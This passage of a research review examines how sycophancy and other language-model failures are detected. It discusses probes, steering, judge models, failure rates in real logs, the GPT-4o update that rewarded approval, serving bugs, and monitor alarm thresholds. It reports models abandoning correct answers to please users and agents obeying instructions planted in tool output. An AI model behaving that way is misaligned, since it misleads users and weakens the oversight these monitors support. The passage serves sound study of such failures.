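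Buchan separates sycophancy from consistent opinion by presenting both sides of each topic in separate conversations. Llama agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, which suggests a preference rather than sycophancy. It agreed with both sides on cats and dogs, tea and coffee, and five other topics. Testing whether a probe can identify which of these patterns a topic falls into would be stricter than testing whether it can predict the word "yes".

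### Following a model sentence by sentence

A reasoning model's agreement may develop over many sentences. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong answer. In the prompts, the user describes a personal connection to a topic, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

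To measure a sentence's effect, he had the model complete the trace 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the drop in the share of right answers:

$$\text{importance} = \text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}$$

If 16 of 20 completions are right without the sentence and 4 of 20 are right with it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one trace, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests that tidal waves are the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model starts well, then cites the village as a reason to choose tidal waves.

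Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with 74 to 85 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Duszenko also predicted how strongly the model leaned towards the user after each sentence, measured as

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{right answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}$$

In the tsunami example, the log-odds of the right answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4, or from odds of about 220 to 1 in its favour to 11 to 1 against. A small neural network using the activations accounted for 48 to 74 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, depending on the model, while a linear formula accounted for 14 to 46 per cent.

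The comparison with text is less favourable to the probes. Duszenko trained a classifier on word frequencies and gave it the same task as the probe, using a lower importance threshold of 0.2:

| Model | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Llama was the only model in which the activations clearly added information beyond the text. In Falcon, the text classifier did better than the activations by 8.7 percentage points. These baselines only test anchor detection, so they don't show whether text could also predict how strong the lean is.

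Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines attention with a different kind of memory, stores the signal in parts that the probe didn't read. But the paper attributes Falcon's main results to layer 34 and later reports that the same layer performed exactly at chance. The figures can't support any explanation until that contradiction is resolved.

The study also reports a puzzlingly high number of sycophantic anchors, 1,462 from only 101 sycophantic traces, or more than 14 per trace. Accuracy can drop by 50 percentage points at most twice before it reaches zero, so it must have recovered repeatedly. These recoveries don't fit the idea that an anchor commits the model to an answer.

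Probes were 55 to 68 per cent accurate at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73 to 78 per cent accurate at the anchor. Duszenko reasonably concludes that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome. The prompt may still make the model lean towards one outcome early, since 68 per cent is well above chance.

### Steering is a different kind of evidence

A probe with a high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about sycophancy, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, much as Lu and colleagues did with the assistant axis. If the direction affects sycophancy, changing the multiple should change how often the model gives in.

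Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and then challenged the answers with phrases such as "are you sure?". In Gemma, a probe on the main activations passed from layer to layer was 99.6 per cent accurate, but steering with the probe's weights barely changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer (41.2 per cent, compared with 40.7 without steering).

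Steering worked better on attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Genadi and colleagues trained a probe for each head and steered only the heads with the most accurate probes:

| Intervention | Gemma: right answers abandoned | Llama: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
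| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in main activations | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The random directions are an essential control because, in Llama, one of them lowered the rate more than steering the main activations did. The reduction from steering those activations is therefore not evidence that the probe found a direction specific to sycophancy. Steering Llama's heads had a much larger effect. Gemma's effect is modest, amounting to roughly four answers, since the percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions. On a separate exam benchmark, steering Llama's heads worked about as well as the instruction to stay truthful.

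The attention heads with the most accurate probes attended particularly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. But a model can apologize without changing its answer. After steering, Gemma still wrote to one user, "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and then repeated its correct answer about dinosaurs, so a detector that relied on apologies would have wrongly flagged the reply.

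Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with one for truthfulness. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma more accurate but no less likely to give in. This is some evidence that sycophancy probes detect more than false statements, at least in Gemma.

Steering can also affect more than its target. Buchan steered Llama-3-8B using the difference between its average activations for disagreement and agreement. This cut agreement by 89 per cent on topics where the model had endorsed both sides, but it also made the model less willing to affirm well-established facts, by 14 or 20 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Steering reduced both sycophantic and factual agreement even though their activations were distinguishable. A test that counted only sycophantic agreement would have missed the drop in factual agreement.

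The best direction for detecting a behaviour is not always the best for steering it. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected best and the difference of averages steered best. For sycophancy, the difference of averages detected best and logistic regression steered best, and the best layer for steering could come well before the best layer for detection. An operator who only needs detection should therefore choose a probe by how well it detects on held-out conversations, regardless of how well it steers.

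### When the trace and the answer disagree

Operators without access to activations may still have the reasoning trace. A model grader can read the trace, identify the answer it supports, and compare that with the answer the user received. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how many integers have a square below 50 and suggests 7. In its reasoning, the model lists the integers from −7 to 7, counts 15, and identifies the suggestion as wrong, but it then answers 7. The grader doesn't need the correct answer to flag this mismatch. A mismatch could also be an ordinary slip, but sycophancy is more likely when the final answer matches the user's suggestion.

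Chang builds this check into a system called Regulated Causal Anchoring. If a judge model rejects a response, the first model receives a critique of it and tries again, with instructions to ignore the user's hints. Chang reports that, on 500 school mathematics problems, GPT-5.1 never gave the user's wrong answer under this system and accepted 88 per cent of correct hints. Methods in which the model reviewed or voted on its own answers left sycophancy at about 8 to 9 per cent.

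The experiment doesn't test the check as described. The main text says that the judge has no access to the right answer, but the judge prompt in the appendix includes that answer and asks whether the response matches it. The competing methods weren't given the right answer. The appendix also says that the system achieves zero sycophancy "by construction". If every retry fails, the software selects a non-sycophantic response or gives no answer, so this rule partly accounts for the zero.

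The results also conflict, since the main table reports a sycophancy rate of zero for GPT-3.5 under this system, while an appendix table reports 24 to 32 per cent on the same problems, depending on the judge. On 100 harder problems, GPT-5.1 still gave the user's wrong answer 3 to 4 per cent of the time. Comparing the trace with the answer is still a sensible idea, but testing it would require a judge that is not given the answer key or told whether the hint is correct.

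### Reasoning that justifies the user's answer

Even a well-tested version of this check would miss a trace that argues for the user's answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied how often reasoning prevents sycophancy and what the remaining cases look like. They gave six models more than 6,000 questions, with and without a suggested answer from the user or a Stanford professor. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. For four of the models, the table shows how often they replaced a right answer with the suggested wrong one:

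| Model | User's suggestion: direct → reasoning | Professor's suggestion: direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in most cases. On questions with a right answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only exception among the six models. On questions of opinion, reasoning also made GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 more likely to accept the user's suggestion. Some of the reduction is a smaller improvement than it appears, because the measure counts only switches to the suggested answer. With reasoning, Llama moved to a third option in 31 to 37 per cent of cases, up from 4 to 5 per cent without it. Feng and colleagues treat this as independent reasoning, but if the original answer was right, the third option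 is also wrong.

They then used a model grader to classify the traces that ended in sycophantic answers from the three open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma 2. On questions with a right answer, the most common pattern was a trace that supported a different answer, or none, before jumping to the suggested one. Comparing the trace with the answer could catch many of these. It would miss traces that reached the suggested answer through a calculation error or an invented fact, because in those the answer follows from the stated reasoning.

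On questions of opinion, the most common pattern was a one-sided argument. In one case, a novelist feels guilty that he enjoys writing torture scenes his story needs, and the user suggests that he stop. Qwen lists ethical and psychological reasons to stop, gives almost no weight to the story, and agrees with the user. The trace fully supports the answer, so there is no mismatch between them to detect.

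Simple text statistics may not help much either. Response length, vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion. However, this comparison included traces in which the model resisted the suggestion, so sycophantic traces alone might still differ. Duszenko found differences in wording with a text classifier, but in other models and at the level of single sentences.

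A trace that never mentions the user's suggestion is not in itself a warning sign, because the trace usually didn't mention it even when reasoning led a model away from a suggestion it had accepted in its direct answer. Feng and colleagues looked inside the three open models and found that the models already leaned towards the suggested answer before writing their first token, and that this lean could grow or reverse during the reasoning.

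An operator could catch a persuasive but one-sided trace by removing the user's opinion and running the question again, which is how Feng and colleagues identified sycophancy. This requires generating a second response, and the operator still has to decide whether the user gave the model a good reason to change its answer.

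## How often do these failures occur in real use, and who notices them?

Most of the experiments so far used questions that researchers chose, often because models get them wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary conversations. Estimating that requires reading many real conversations, and researchers have left most of the reading to model graders.

### Failures in public ChatGPT logs

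WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts without their names. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to look for failures in the English-language conversations and for signs that the user had noticed them. ChatGPT failed to achieve the user's goal in 29,640 of the 168,563 conversations they analysed, or 18 per cent. Of these failures, 78 per cent were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

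The labelling has two stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a transcript, gives it one of four quality grades, and attaches any of 28 tags that apply, such as "explicit user correction", with the passage that supports each one. Fixed rules then sort the conversations in which the model didn't achieve the user's goal. If one of these has a tag for an open complaint or correction, it is a visible failure. Otherwise it belongs to one or more of eight archetypes:

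| Archetype | What the tags record |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The model states false or unverified information with unwarranted certainty |
| Silent mismatch | The model misunderstands, quietly substitutes something else, or makes a factual error |
| Drift | The answer departs from the topic, scope or format requested |
| Death spiral | A request or response recurs with little change |
| Contradiction unravel | The model contradicts itself |
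| Walkaway | The user stops before reaching the goal |
| Partial recovery | The model corrects itself or partly succeeds, but the goal is still not met |
| Mystery failure | The goal is not met, and no other tag applies |

In one conversation, a user asks which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT names Baltimore. Asked for numbers, it gives 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. When the user asks which city had the most homicides, it names Chicago. The user never objects, and the grader labels the conversation as both a "confidence trap" and a "contradiction unravel".

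Those two archetypes correspond roughly to confident error and loss of coherence. The death spiral refers to repetition across messages, by either party, not to the token loops that fill a response to its length limit. None of the tags covers sycophancy, and the study doesn't cover overthinking because the models behind WildChat wrote no reasoning traces.

The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. The grader put 37 per cent of the conversations below its top grade, but Potts and Sudhof consider some of these broadly successful, such as one in which the user asked for a 50-word summary and got 100 words.

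About 64 per cent of the conversations contain only one user message. In these, the user wrote nothing after the model's reply, so the transcript could hardly show a complaint. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible falls to 54.7 per cent. If every failure in a one-message conversation counted as invisible, these figures imply that about half of all failures occurred in one-message conversations.

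The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how often users don't point out a failure. But a user who says nothing may have missed the error, corrected it without saying so, or found the answer good enough. Among the ten most common subjects, only software development had a clearly higher rate of visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because its users are often experts working on something they can check.

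### Would better models fail in the same way?

Because WildChat's conversations are old, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 review 1,038 of the failed ones to assess whether the failures would persist with a more capable model. It judged that 94 per cent probably would, because most had little to do with ability. In 79 per cent, the model had answered when it should have asked what the user wanted. For example, one teacher requested 75 words of directions for a staff meeting. The model didn't ask about the subject or grade level, and it gave generic advice that exceeded the word limit.

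Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that this is one model's forecast, not a measurement. They suggest testing it by labelling conversations with more recent models in the same way.

Such a test could make newer models look better than they are. A grader much stronger than GPT-4 can easily detect GPT-4's mistakes, but it may make the same mistakes as a model of its own strength and count them as successes. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that this gap in ability helped them and that anyone monitoring the newest models would lack it. Giving newer models the old prompts would be simpler, but it couldn't show how the rest of a conversation would have gone, because the user would have been replying to different text.

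### What agreement between graders proves

The two authors each read 100 transcripts alongside the grader's analysis and judged the labels to be good. This is a lenient check, because agreeing with a label is easier than producing the same one independently. Claude Opus also confirmed 93 per cent of the failures it reviewed and found another 2 per cent plausible. But it saw only conversations that the first grader had marked as failures, so its review could catch false alarms but not missed failures.

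A stricter check has two graders label the same conversations separately and compares the results case by case. Cohen's kappa, which Beesetty used for this purpose, corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as before. Suppose two graders each flag 10 of 100 conversations, and only four of the flagged conversations are the same. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither flagged, so $p_o$ is 0.88. $p_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Although the graders agree on 88 per cent of conversations, each leaves unflagged six of the ten that the other flagged.

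Comparing totals can hide the same problem. When Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel 2,000 conversations, the archetypes occurred in much the same proportions as before, but two graders can produce identical proportions while choosing different conversations. (GPT-5.2 found many more mystery failures, which the authors put down to its attaching too few tags.)

A high kappa between two models would not show that either is right, because a misreading they share counts as agreement. Only comparison with human labels can reveal such shared errors. In Beesetty's study, people and a grader agreed far better on whether an answer was correct than on the type of failure, so the counts for individual archetypes are less trustworthy than the judgement that a conversation failed.

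### Sycophancy in requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy, which the WildChat study left out. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations in March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and picked out the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these. The rate was 25 per cent for relationship advice and 38 per cent for spirituality. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the requests, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

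The grader looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It can judge some of this from a transcript. If Claude tells a user that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story, the claim is too confident even if it happens to be true. But the grader can't establish what the partner did, whether the user took the advice, or whether it turned out well.

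The grader's error rates also affect the 9 per cent figure. Suppose it caught 80 per cent of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. A measured rate of 9 per cent would then mean a true rate of about 5 per cent. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grader's decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, and warns that the grader may still misclassify some. The grader also belongs to the same family of models as the assistant, so both may fail to recognise the same kinds of sycophancy.

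Comparisons between topics are more reliable than the overall rate, provided the grader makes the same errors on every topic. It may make different errors on spirituality, where a sympathetic tone is hard to distinguish from endorsement. Pulipaka and colleagues found that one published measure of validation mostly detected sympathy.

The sycophancy rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic has more difficulty staying neutral under pressure when it hears only one side of the story. This is plausible and fits the experiments in which users challenge correct answers. But some of the difference in sycophancy rates may come from the scoring, because failing to keep a position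 counts as sycophancy and Claude can only do that when a user challenges it.

Anthropic then used common forms of pushback to write training scenarios for later models. To test those models, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The test is deliberately difficult, so it doesn't provide a new estimate of how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

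### What ratings and replies pick up

User ratings need no grader, but few users give them. Users of a 2022 chatbot gave a thumbs-up to 2.6 per cent of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2 per cent, and only 31 per cent of users ever rated anything, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). The ratings were still informative. Paid reviewers called the liked messages good more often than the rest, and the disliked ones much less often, though they didn't always agree with the user.

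Users' follow-up messages are a more plentiful source of evidence. *WildReward* (2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as neutral (82 per cent), negative (17 per cent) or positive (1 per cent). Most of the neutral messages asked for something new. Satisfied users rarely say so, so a lack of praise is not a sign of trouble. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up after the first reply.

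Some complaints are wrong, as when a user objects to a model's correct refusal of a sensitive request (*WildReward*). *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) therefore checked whether negative feedback might come from refusals or badly written prompts before attributing it to poor answers. It concluded that such feedback helps researchers understand users but is noisy as training data.

User reports undercount sycophancy because the people best placed to report it are the ones who enjoyed it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a grader to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with those values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

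In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who choose to rate are not typical users, so the size of this effect may not generalise. They also rate before they know what follows. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition, but a company that tracked only ratings could have counted the original exchanges as successes.

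### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every check before release.

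The new version looked good in the company's standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also looked good in the A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users trying it with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

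Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't mention sycophancy, and several were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague impressions against favourable metrics and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test's measures included user ratings and the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are better, and adding more users to the test would not have fixed this. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

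After monitoring the release for two days, OpenAI could see the problem. It says early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, revealed it, but does not say which was decisive. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the A/B results are good.

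### When the serving software is at fault

A model can also start producing bad text when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the software and hardware that run Claude:

| Fault | Effect on the text | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse responses | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
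| An error in the configuration of some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
| A compiler bug in the step that selects tokens | The likeliest token sometimes vanished from the options | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The share of requests affected understates how many people encountered the routing fault. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests independently, somebody who makes 100 requests has a 55 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. But these faults were not independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others were unaffected,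 which helps to explain why the reports contradicted each other.

The compiler bug was hard to diagnose. Claude's software computed the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different operations could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around the symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a fast but approximate search for the most likely tokens. This second bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

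In principle, a monitor of token probabilities could detect when software repeatedly skips the most likely token. The configuration error would be harder to detect this way because it gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong.

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month because the first reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks didn't register the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

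The company had some reason to be cautious about complaints. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the episode was notable because complaints that a model has gotten worse often turn out to be unfounded. In this case, Opus 4.1 had been worse for some requests over 56.5 hours.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous ones on its live systems. Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, this time in its programming tools and related products:

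- On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and it reversed this on 7 April after users said that they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when somebody resumed a session after an hour's break. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had done things. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive.
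- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. A broader set later included one evaluation on which scores fell by 3 per cent, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use again did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated changes made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company, and the other hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic does not say what share of sessions was affected. It says users made the fixes possible by sending in specific, reproducible examples.

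*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, grew in the autumn of 2025 while the main product metrics and the team's own use showed nothing wrong. The team found no single large cause, but it did find some older hardware that performed slightly worse, summaries of long sessions that lost accuracy each time the software repeated them, and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions, too few to noticeably change an average.

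Users complained that tasks took longer, although the recorded response times had improved. In some of the sessions they reported, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so a task could be slow even when each request was fast. The users were right about the delay, because the team had been measuring the time for each request rather than for the whole task. A new feedback command helped most by letting engineers trace a complaint to the exact machine that had produced the answer.

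### Choosing between the signals

These cases involve four ways of noticing a failure, each with its own gaps:

| Signal | Works best for | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Errors that annoy people | Flattery, errors that look right, and the views of most users, who never rate |
| Complaints | New problems that nobody thought to test | Faults too rare to stand out from ordinary grumbling |
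| Expert testers | Changes of manner before a release | Intermittent faults, and faults that their own setup hides |
| Model graders | Known failures in conversations where nobody objected | Failures outside their instructions or beyond their ability |

User ratings are the worst of the four methods for detecting the failures that matter most here, because a wrong answer can still satisfy the user if it is confident or agreeable. Only a model grader can search at scale through conversations that users thought were fine. But it first needs a definition of the failure, which often comes from complaints or testers.

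OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained after the release of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed some goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. The check found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's output. A later analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of the word, or about 78 times as many per response as everything else. That led the company to find a training reward that favoured such metaphors.

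Here a word count could turn a few people's impression into a measured rate and then locate the source. No single word identifies sycophancy or confident errors, so an operator measuring them in live traffic needs a grader or another detector to judge each conversation. Some of those judgements will be false alarms.

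## Does a signal that separates failures in tests make a usable alarm?

Failures may be much rarer in live traffic than they usually are in test sets. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses fail, and a detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-positive rate checks them all. It flags 90 of the failures and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound responses, so only 1.8 per cent of its 5,085 alarms are correct.

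The general formula needs three numbers: the share of responses that fail ($\pi$), the detection rate ($d$) and the false-positive rate ($f$).

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With the same detector and more failures, the result changes completely:

| Share of responses that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
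| 18% | 16,200 | 4,100 | 80% |

The last row uses roughly the failure rate that Potts and Sudhof found in old ChatGPT logs. At that rate, an operator could act on most alarms.

When failures are rare, raising the detection rate barely improves precision. Catching all 100 failures in the first row would raise precision only to 2.0 per cent. For half its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the formula to faked images. If 1 per cent of images are fakes, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest has about 48 per cent precision, compared with 15 per cent in the second row.

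### False alarms add up over a response

A monitor that checks a response at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check of a sound response does so with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At 5 per cent per step, this comes to 23 per cent over five steps, 40 per cent over ten and 64 per cent over twenty.

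Real steps are rarely independent, because a response that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits for this case. The chance of a false alarm somewhere in the response is lowest, at $p$, when the same responses trigger every check. It is highest, at $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger), when different responses trigger each check. For ten steps at 5 per cent, the chance could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent.

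More data on single steps can't narrow this range. The operator has to set the threshold on whole responses, by recording the highest score in each sound response and choosing a threshold that few of these scores exceed. If an agent may attempt a task several times and a person reviews each flagged task once, the operator should set the threshold on whole tasks, including all attempts.

### High AUROC, no detections

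An operator usually starts from the highest acceptable false-positive rate. AUROC doesn't show how a detector performs within that limit. Imagine a test in which 8 per cent of the sound responses score higher than every failure, and the other 92 per cent score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch a single failure also flags at least 8 per cent of the sound responses. If the limit is 5 per cent, the detector catches no failures.

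Gao found something close to this in an audit of four settings. In each one, he trained monitors on text, on activations and on both, then set thresholds for 5 and 10 per cent false alarms on separate sound cases before scoring the test cases. These are the results for the monitors that combined text and activations:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
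|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey injected instructions | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

None of these monitors targets loops, overthinking, loss of coherence or sycophancy. The web-agent setting is the closest, since it concerns ordinary task failure. The audit is evidence about how monitors behave as alarms, but it can't show how well any signal for those four failures would work.

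In AgentDojo, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a tool's output that contains planted instructions. A monitor then uses the model's activations at the next request to predict whether the agent will follow those instructions. Gao ran each case ten times. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5 per cent setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. At the 10 per cent setting it caught four.

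Part of this gap arises because the AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the 38 are whole cases. Gao also reports a per-case AUROC of 0.80 for the main activation monitor, which read only the last token. The sample is small too, and Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases. Zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8 per cent, but even that rate would be useless for an alarm.

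The monitors also raised more false alarms than their thresholds were meant to allow. With a target of 10 per cent, the false-alarm rate was 18.7 per cent for the main activation monitor and 20.0 per cent for the combined one. If the test cases had resembled the cases used to set the threshold, a rate of 18.7 per cent or more would have occurred less than 0.2 per cent of the time. False alarms can be concentrated in one kind of task even when the overall rate is low. With a target of 5 per cent, the text monitor's overall rate was 2.7 per cent, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3 per cent.

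Activations helped in two settings. For high-stakes inputs, adding them to a text classifier raised detection at the 5 per cent setting from 37.8 to 64.2 per cent. For refusals, detection rose from 61.3 to 71.9 per cent, even though the text monitor already included forecasts from a larger language model. Some of the refusal requests had appeared in the training data, but a gain of 8.3 percentage points remained on the 762 that hadn't. The gains were smaller at the 10 per cent setting, and the one for high-stakes inputs was not clearly different from zero. Neither monitor met Gao's requirement of 80 per cent detection at both settings.

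The monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse alarm. In a further experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-positive rates below 10 per cent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10 per cent setting rose from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at the 5 per cent setting did much worse than the original. The experiment therefore shows only that AUROC and detection at a given setting can move in opposite directions.

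*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found the same gap in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. At a 5 per cent budget, detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85 caught fewer than 20 per cent of the jailbreaks for some kinds of attack.

### How many sound cases a threshold needs

ST-WebAgentBench has no detection rates in the table because Gao had too few sound cases to set a threshold. The minimum follows from a short calculation. Suppose an operator collects $m$ independent sound cases and uses the strictest threshold they support, which is the highest score among them. Now consider the score that exactly 5 per cent of all sound cases exceed. If all $m$ cases happen to fall below that score, the threshold will be too low, and the true false-positive rate will be above 5 per cent. The chance of this is $0.95^m$. To be 95 per cent confident of staying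 within the budget, the operator needs

$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

and so at least 59 cases. A 10 per cent budget needs 29, and ST-WebAgentBench had 23. Gao's software therefore raised no alarms at all, and he reports this as an abstention, since a monitor that never fires has a false-positive rate of zero automatically.

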